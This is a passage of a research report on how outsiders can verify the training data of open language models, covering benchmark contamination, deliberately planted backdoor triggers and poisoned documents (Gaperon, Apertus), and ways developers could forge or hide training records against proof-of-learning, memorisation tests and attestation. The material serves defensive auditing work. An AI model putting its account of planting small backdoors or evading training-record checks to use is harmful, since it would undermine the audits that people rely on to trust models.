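With a fully open model, a researcher who notices a behaviour can search the training data for text that might have taught it. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Researchers used InfiniGram, a tool that counts how often an exact string appears in a huge collection of text, to search for each MMLU question in the training data of OLMo 1 and OLMo 2. They treated any exact match as a possible leak, and found 1% of the questions in OLMo 1's data and 24% in OLMo 2's. Some of the matches came from an educational website that had copied much of the electrical engineering part of MMLU, including the answers and explanations. The website was in DCLM, a filtered web dataset that the OLMo 2 team had used.

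The share may have risen so much because OLMo 2's data had gone through a different classifier from OLMo 1's. Developers use these small classifiers to pick out high-quality web pages. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions with their solutions among 99,965 ordinary web documents, then had several classifiers rank all 100,000. The DCLM classifier put all 25 documents from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that top 5%, the share of these documents would rise from 25 in 100,000 to 25 in 5,000, a twentyfold increase. The classifier probably favours them because its developers trained it to recognise short questions followed by direct answers.

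This explanation is very clear and required no cooperation from the developer, but it does not show that the leaked questions raised OLMo 2's score. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did 6.2 percentage points better on the matched questions than on the rest, but an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model had the same gap and Llama 3.1 8B had a larger one, 8.4 points. Those models may have seen the same website, or the matched questions may be easier. Exact matching also misses reworded questions and flags generic ones, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

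Intermediate checkpoints can narrow the search. If a behaviour first appears during Olmo 3's midtraining, a researcher can start by searching 100 billion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion. Mao and colleagues used this method to narrow down the effect of random rewards on OLMo 2.

To confirm the cause, researchers still have to retrain a model on altered text, as Tice and colleagues did in their experiment. This is expensive for pretraining but often affordable for post-training. In September 2026, the Allen Institute (Ai2) described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace an unwanted behaviour to individual examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements from the training.

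### A model family with a published answer key

Gaperon, the French-English model family that Antoun and colleagues searched for backdoor features, is useful for testing these methods because its developers have published what they hid in it. Its models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, a realistic amount. For each of the two language-switching triggers, Godey and colleagues scattered 25,600 poisoned documents through the pretraining data, each appearing once. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest. The team also planted 130 entries of invented facts, which other researchers can use to study how models learn false information.

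Garlic, a version of Gaperon, also has known contamination, because the team continued its training on a mix that included the test questions from common benchmarks. The 24-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 52.2% to 79.8%. An AI judge rated the writing of an 8-billion-parameter Garlic model only slightly worse than before.

Garlic also did better on some tests that the team had left out of the training. One 8-billion-parameter version scored 56.3% on CareQA, a healthcare test, up from 39.4% before the contaminated training. Researchers often check for contamination by giving a model a new test and seeing whether its score collapses, as Qwen's ability to complete questions did. A model like Garlic can pass this check even though its developers trained it on several other tests.

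Gaperon is a fairly easy target for backdoor detectors, though. Its training data contained about 100 times as many poisoned documents per trigger as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, and each trigger is a fixed phrase. Apertus contains a much weaker example. Its developers added 50 conversations meant to make it answer in German after a trigger, and trained it on each one twice. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the trigger did not work reliably. That fits with the pretraining experiments, in which 100 poisoned documents were also too few.

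### Why published data is not proof

Godey and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to verify that a fully open model was trained on the data its developer reported. The obvious check is to repeat the training, which would cost about $2.75 million for Olmo 3's largest model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that no two training runs return exactly the same result. Tiny rounding differences between runs add up, so a mismatch in the weights wouldn't prove that the developer lied.

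A dishonest developer could publish almost everything and leave out one short but influential stage, like the last 1% of training in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. An insider could also fine-tune or edit the finished weights without changing the published dataset.

Even if the developer's account is true, the published training data could contain poisoned documents that the developer never noticed. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, Olmo 3's pretraining data holds about 5.9 billion documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 24 million. Someone who read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

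Searching the training data works far better when a researcher knows what to look for. If a user reports that a strange phrase makes the model misbehave, a researcher can find every document that contains the phrase. A program could also look for rare phrases that always come before unusual text, but this would miss a backdoor triggered by a topic rather than a specific phrase.

### Rerunning part of the training

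Researchers have proposed several ways to link a set of weights to its training data without repeating the whole run:

| Method | What the developer records | What the checker recomputes | Cost of checking | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Data order, settings, checkpoints | Selected stretches of training | Depends on how much the checker reruns | Image classifier with about 25 million parameters |
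| Partial retraining of a language model | The same, plus the data | Selected stretches of training | Depends on how much the checker reruns | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters |
| Proof-of-training-data | The same, with a random seed calculated from the data | The model's error on about 1% of the data, and any suspicious stretches | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any reruns | Pythia with 1 billion parameters |
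| Secure hardware | Signed hashes of the data, program and weights | Signatures and hashes, but no training | Small for the checker | Apparently no published case for a large language model's pretraining |

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to let developers show that they had done the work of training a model and so had a claim to own it. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records which data came between them. The checker starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next stretch, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the checker calculates

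error = |Ŵ − W₁| / average of |Ŵ − W₀| and |W₁ − W₀|,

where W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W₁ is the developer's next one and Ŵ is the checker's result. The bars mean the distance between two sets of weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights and starts at (0, 0). If the developer's next checkpoint is (10, 0) and the checker gets (10, 1), the error is about 0.10, which could be rounding. If the developer's checkpoint is (6, 8) and the checker gets (10, 0), the error is about 0.89, and the developer probably trained on something else. The checker sets the threshold by rerunning honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary.

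Later researchers found ways to forge these records. Choi and colleagues explain that a developer could choose starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or construct data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Proof-of-learning was also meant to stop only forgers who use less computing power than the original training. That assumption makes sense for a thief claiming someone else's model, but a developer with something to hide might be willing to use more.

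How much protection partial retraining gives depends on how widely the developer departed from its record. If a share q of the stretches are false and the checker reruns r of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false stretch is about

1 − (1 − q)ʳ.

If a checker reruns ten of 1,000 stretches of training, chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one that was falsely reported is 99.9% if half of them were, but 1% if only one was. Rerunning ten stretches of Olmo 3's training would cost roughly $27,500. To have a 95% chance of picking a single false one, the checker would need to rerun 950.

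Fully open releases include the checkpoints, data and code, so anyone can try to verify the developer's account of the training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran a short replication of OLMo 2's training, but they used it to measure how efficient their own design was. To audit the released weights, someone would have to continue training from the published checkpoints and compare the results with those weights.

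### Testing what the model had just learned

Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to decide which stretches to rerun. They found that language models remember text best just after training on it, and that the memory then fades. The checker can measure this for a piece of text d with

memory = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss is lower when the model predicts the text better. Suppose the loss on unseen text is 3.0 throughout. If the model first saw d between checkpoints 6 and 7, its loss on d might be 3.0 at checkpoint 6, 2.8 at checkpoint 7 and 2.9 at checkpoint 10, so the memory score goes from 0 to 0.2 and then back to 0.1. If the score never rises at checkpoint 7, the developer probably did not train on d when it claimed to. The checker needs to test only about 1% of the text, and since no training is involved, this can cover every stretch.

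The team tried to fool the test with false records of GPT-2's training. In one attack, the record began with checkpoints from one training run and then switched to another, which would let a developer hide what the second model had learned before the switch. The weights changed abruptly at the switch, and the later checkpoints had not memorized the text in the false early history. Filling the gap with averages of the two models hid the abrupt change, but those invented checkpoints showed no recent memorization of the text they had supposedly just been trained on.

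The method also ties the training to one dataset in advance. The developer uses a hash of the whole dataset as the random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document would produce a completely different order. If the developer swapped in a cleaner dataset afterwards, its checkpoints would no longer match the order the new data required. This works only if the developer sets it up before training, so it can't verify the training of Qwen2.5 or any other model whose developer did not.

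Text that the developer trained on but left out of the record is harder to detect, because checkers can't measure the model's memory of text they don't have. Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one stretch of GPT-2's training, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more in computer code. The memory test didn't detect either addition. However, the weights had changed more than usual during that stretch, and rerunning it revealed the difference.

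A backdoor would take far less text. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, into the training data of their smallest model. One stretch of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training had about 490 million tokens, so even if all the poisoned documents fell within it, they would make up less than 0.1% of the text. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a small amount of extra data or a small edit to the weights.

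The method has other practical limits:

- It does not cover reinforcement learning, because the training text does not exist in advance.
- The checker has to see the data, weights and code, which most companies treat as secrets, and needs hardware that can repeat part of the run.
- The memory effect seemed weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. A late undisclosed stage might be harder to notice for that reason.

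Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal and do not claim that they are secure against every attack. In principle, a developer could instead prove cryptographically that it ran the whole computation correctly, but they consider this too slow to be practical.

### Signed records from the hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the program and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. For a training run, the signed statement could include hashes of the dataset, the training program and the finished weights. A checker would confirm the signatures and compare these hashes with hashes of the published files, without repeating any training.

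A signed record produced by the training chips would be much stronger evidence than a developer's word, and it could also cover reinforcement learning. But the developer has to run every stage in protected mode, across thousands of chips, and the record has to be unbroken from the first stage to the last. A single unattested fine-tune at the end could introduce a backdoor. The checker also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly defeated such protections by tampering with the hardware, and a developer that owns its data centre could easily get the access needed to do the same.

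A more basic limitation of attestation and retraining is that neither would reveal that an outsider had poisoned web pages the developer unknowingly included in the training data. The developer's record would still be true, so every check would succeed.

### Disclosure laws and bills of materials

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main categories of data, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies have to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled. The template also covers user data and text generated by other models.

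The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Qwen2.5 is one of these, so researchers can't expect a summary for it yet.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of the training data for generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. The description must include the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they include personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. Developers don't have to publish the data itself. xAI challenged the law in court shortly before it took effect.

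Neither law requires enough detail to expose a backdoor. Poisoned pages on an obscure website would not appear in a list of the largest domains, and poisoned edits to Wikipedia would appear only as "wikipedia.org". A summary probably would not have revealed that Qwen2.5's data included MATH-500 either, since the questions may have come from sources it could accurately describe as "public code repositories". The laws could help more with training that a company knows about but hasn't disclosed. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs and left this out of a required summary would risk a penalty as well as embarrassment.

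A bill of materials is a more detailed record in a format that software can read. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats that software companies already use to list the components of a program, now have fields for models and datasets. A developer can list the base model, each dataset with its hash, the training software and the licences. Publishing such a file for a model is mostly voluntary. These files are most useful after somebody finds a problem such as a poisoned dataset, because a program can then search thousands of them for every model that lists it. But the developer writes the file, so it would not include a fine-tuning stage that an insider kept secret.

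## What do researchers check today, and which study designs need less trust?

Nobody outside a company can fully verify its account of how it trained a model. Researchers can still record which model files they used, test for known problems and choose a study design that requires less trust in the developer. In a small sample of recent papers, most of the papers tested models from several developers, but few recorded exactly which files they ran.

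### What ten recent papers report

The sample consists of ten papers from 2025 and 2026. Seven are interpretability or alignment studies chosen for their subject. Four of these appeared earlier in this report: *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, and the papers by Haselhorst and colleagues and Mao and colleagues. Of the other three, *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) compares GPT-2's internal circuits across tasks, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count the letters in a word, and *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and people group moral concepts.

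The last three papers came from a search for work that records model versions. They are examples of good practice and reveal nothing about how common it is, so the table counts only the seven:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of seven |
|---|---|
| Name and size of every model | 5 |
| Where the files came from | 3 |
| Revision or hash of the weights | 0 |
| Version of the software that ran the model | 0 |
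| Numerical precision | 0 |
| Models from more than one developer | 6 |
| Scan of the starting model for backdoors | 0 |
| Test for contamination | 0 |
| Reliance on a starting model assumed to be clean | 1 |

These counts come from only seven papers, too few to represent the field. They are based on the passages where each paper describes its models and set-up, so they may miss details in its code or appendix. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a similar small audit, found two papers whose public code pages disclosed more than the papers did. It estimates that a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second person to check the scoring.

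Some of the gaps matter less than others. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels* tells readers to get GPT-2 from its "standard provider", which is a small risk for such an old and widely copied model. Mao and colleagues identify each OLMo checkpoint by its training stage and token count, which is almost as precise as a revision. They also avoided contamination by generating new questions. But anyone repeating the letter-counting study has to assume that the 12 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models now on Hugging Face are the ones the team downloaded. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that comparing hashes would expose a tampered copy, but that not all users know to do this or make a habit of it.

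Of the three papers found by searching, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) keeps the most complete record. For every experiment, its software saves the model's revision, the type of graphics card and the software versions. The revision it recorded for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matches the one in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a medical study that lists a revision for each of its models, so readers can see that two unrelated teams tested the same files.

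*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes that detect risky requests, also gives revisions. Two of its models are abliterated copies uploaded by third parties, so the revisions identify the copies but don't show what else the uploaders changed. The study also recorded the hash of a 4-bit model but could not confirm that it was made from the same weights as the full-precision version, so it doesn't attribute differences between the two to compression alone. The last paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), records its model identifiers, settings and random seeds, and attaches a hash to every number it reports.

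Some teams have no files to hash because they study models hosted by someone else. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports experiments on models hosted by NDIF, an American research service that gives outsiders access to the internal activity of open-weight models. Using a host makes large models affordable to study, but the team has to trust the host as well as the developer.

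### What conferences ask

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. If a paper uses an existing model, the checklist asks authors to credit the model's creators, state the version and, if possible, give a web address. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for major language-processing conferences, asks for the same details, along with the version and settings of software packages. Both ask authors to discuss strong assumptions and how well their results hold up if those assumptions fail.

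Neither checklist has an item for a hash, a backdoor scan or a statement of what is unknown about a model's training. Authors can also answer "no" to an item if they give a good reason. An author who wrote "Llama-3.1-8B" could reasonably believe they had stated the version.

Michaelov and colleagues propose a more demanding checklist for papers that make claims about how a model behaves in general. Papers that only report that some model did something once are exempt. A reader must be able to obtain the identical model, which requires at least a link and a download date. Enough must also be known about the model to support the claim. To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers need enough information about its design, including the training data, to rule out a confounding cause. Under this rule, many explanations of Qwen's or Llama's behaviour would need a more careful justification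 or a narrower claim.

### Repeating a study on other families

Testing several models was the most common safeguard in the sample, but models from the same provider may not be independent tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models but grouped them into five families, one per provider, because a provider's models often share pretraining methods. By that definition, the seven families in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* would count as six, because OpenAI made both GPT-2 and gpt-oss.

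The experiment by Li, Teng and colleagues shows why this matters. They trained four models so that actions people judge to be morally similar would produce similar internal activity. As a control, they repeated the training with the human judgements shuffled among the actions. They then measured how often attacks from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, succeeded:

| Model | Before training | After training | Reduction (points) | Reduction with shuffled judgements |
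|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.17% | 14.72% | 11.45 | 2.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.48% | 13.33% | 9.15 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.00% | 13.67% | 5.33 | 1.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.33% | 1.33% | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The training helped all four models, but three of them are from the Qwen3 family. Attacks on the fourth, gpt-oss, rarely succeeded even before the training, and a control that used shuffled judgements produced two thirds of its improvement. The control was not perfectly neutral, because the team selected the checkpoint whose internal activity best matched the human judgements. Even so, the HarmBench result is good evidence about Qwen3 but weak evidence about other families. A broader test was more encouraging for gpt-oss, since 22 of 27 attack methods succeeded less often after the training.

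The computing needed to add a model family depends on the experiment. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* only had to run its models, on a single A100 chip. Li, Teng and colleagues had to train theirs on eight H200 chips, and every added model needs its own control runs. Domingues and colleagues had eight models and 13 datasets, so they had 104 combinations to fine-tune, not counting the matched harmless datasets they used as controls. They also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, so two families can seem to agree only because researchers reduced the results to one score.

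Repeating old work can also take more labour than computing. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* used the original code, but it was scattered across several versions, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked.

### Why agreement can mislead

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether conclusions about one model family hold for others. If they do, one possible reason is that the families learned from the same material.

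Suppose undisclosed training has a 20% chance of producing a misleading result in any one family. If three families are independent, the chance that it misleads researchers in all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose half of that 20% comes from a source that all three developers used, such as the same web pages or answers written by the same older model. The chance that all n families mislead is then

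s + (1 − s)qⁿ,

where s is the chance that the shared source produces the misleading result, and q is the chance that a family does so for its own reasons when the shared source does not. Here s is 10% and q is about 11%, so the chance for three families is about 10%, more than 12 times as high as if they were independent. Testing more families that used the same source can never bring it below 10%.

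Many developers use the same web crawls, and DeepSeek trained versions of both Qwen and Llama on its own model's answers. A lineage test can show that two models have unrelated weights, but researchers can't estimate s without knowing what data the developers used. Agreement across model families is therefore most convincing when shared training text is unlikely to explain the finding.

### Using a model with a public history

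Fully open models let researchers look for a shared source in the training data instead of guessing. For example, researchers have searched OLMo 2's training data for leaked MMLU questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recommends starting with small, open models. EleutherAI trained all 16 Pythia models on the same data in the same order, so different training text can't explain why a large Pythia behaves differently from a small one. The data takes up 825 GiB, which fits on a one-terabyte drive.

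The main cost is having to study a weaker model, and the design can't rule out an incomplete record or an unnoticed poisoned document.

Intermediate checkpoints help researchers find out when a behaviour appeared. Mao and colleagues used 64 training runs to compare two neighbouring OLMo 2 checkpoints, and another 64 for an experiment with random tokens. They then saw the same pattern with random tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a result from a model with a public history carried over to two models without one.

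Comparing checkpoints can show when a change happened without showing why. A new training stage may change the learning rate as well as the data, and a model learns many things between two checkpoints. A single training run may also be unusual, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest comparing several runs of the same model with different random seeds.

### Training a model from scratch

Researchers who train their own models don't have to rely on a developer's account of the training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from a model's pretraining data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biology through fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods. With only a downloaded model, the team could not have known whether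 the pretraining data contained such text.

The cost of training a model depends mostly on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Tice and colleagues spent about $40,000 to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. At the same efficiency, a model the size of the smallest in Souly and colleagues' study (600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens) would cost about $76. A university group could afford dozens of these, including repeats with different seeds.

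But such a small model can't do many of the things that worry safety researchers, such as working as an agent for hours, and its results may not hold for larger models. The team also still has to get its training text from somewhere, so poisoned web pages could distort a comparison between two versions of its model if the poison's effect interacts with the change under study. The Singapore report adds that researchers don't yet know which kinds of capability this sort of data filtering works for.

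### Planting a known flaw

When a team reports that it found no hidden behaviour, readers need to know whether its method would have found one. The team can test this by planting a flaw and searching for it in the same way. If it finds the flaw in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 31% for eight trials and 14% for 20.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their comparison method on eight backdoored models, four of which they had made themselves. In every model, prompts that contained the trigger scored higher than ordinary prompts, by about 7 to 205 standard deviations. Near-misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but do not activate the backdoor, scored 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and in two models they fell below the team's threshold for an unusual score. Other related prompts did rank highly for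 those two models, so an auditor's success would depend on which prompts happened to be in the test set.

Their method flagged politically sensitive Chinese topics when they compared Qwen2.5's base and assistant versions. As a control, they also made this comparison for Llama 2, where they expected no such difference and found none. Assistant training in general therefore probably didn't cause the difference in Qwen2.5.

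Each audit requires fine-tuning a full comparison model, which costs more for larger models. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones and warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence". The method also assumes that the comparison model is clean, so planting a flaw reduces the need to trust the researchers' own tools more than it reduces the need to trust the developer.

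### How much checking is worth the effort?

Researchers disagree over how much to demand of studies in documenting where a model came from, though hardly anyone seems to argue in print that its origin should be ignored. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) takes a lenient view, advising reviewers to treat missing version details as grounds for a minor revision in most cases and to reject a paper only if the omissions hide deeper problems.

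The lack of confirmed attacks supports leniency. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) states that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Matsuoka warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence about released models. The team that tried to replicate *Sleeper Agents* found robust backdoors harder to plant than the original paper suggests. If backdoors are this rare, a scanner would mostly produce false alarms, and a small laboratory could better spend its money on another experiment.

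Semgrep draws the opposite conclusion, because nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a model. An expert can work out everything an ordinary program does by taking it apart, but can't do this with a model's weights. Semgrep compares this to a problem the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler could be altered to insert a backdoor into every program it built, including later versions of itself, and inspecting the source code wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine developers' data, filtering and training. It is a software-security company, so it has an interest in people taking such threats seriously, but the academic work on detection supports its main point.

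Others want stricter rules for papers and developers. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject papers that lack enough information about their models or claim more than those models can support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, proposes rejecting papers without review if they don't report the model version and a few related details, which it estimates would take about two sentences. Casper and colleagues want more tests of what happens when someone tampers with an open-weight model, and point out that most technical reports for leading open-weight models include none.

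Those who want stricter checks are right about record-keeping, which takes minutes and catches broken downloads and mistaken versions even if nobody ever plants a backdoor. The case for every team running its own backdoor scan is much weaker, because a scan covers few kinds of backdoor and a clean result adds little reason to trust the model.

Researchers' reliance on the same few model families is a better argument for shared audits. By Dunivin's count, 62% of this year's papers that used several model families included Qwen, so a hidden flaw in Qwen could affect many studies. The same studies could all rely on one good audit. If an audit of a popular release cost $50,000 and 1,000 papers relied on it, the cost would be $50 per paper. Specialists could also run the controls and repeated tests that a single laboratory would probably skip.

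### A specimen statement

A paper can make its dependence on the developer clear in one paragraph. This one, for an invented study of refusals, includes the link and download date that Michaelov and colleagues ask for, and adds what the team tested and what it had to assume:

> We studied Example-8B-Chat, which we downloaded from the developer's Hugging Face page on 3 November 2026. Our code repository gives the link, the full revision and a SHA-256 hash of every file. The developer does not sign its releases. We ran the model in BF16 on one H100 with the developer's chat template, and list all software versions in the repository. The developer has not published its training data or intermediate checkpoints, so we rely on its report for the order of the training stages. We gave the model the first 60% of each of our 400 test questions, and it completed none word for word, but it may have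 seen paraphrases. We did not scan it for backdoors. We repeated the main experiment on a model from another developer and found no relationship between the two models' weights, but they may share training data. The intervention reduces refusals on the prompts we tested, but our results do not show that safety training created the refusals, or that the model behaves the same way on prompts containing an unknown trigger.
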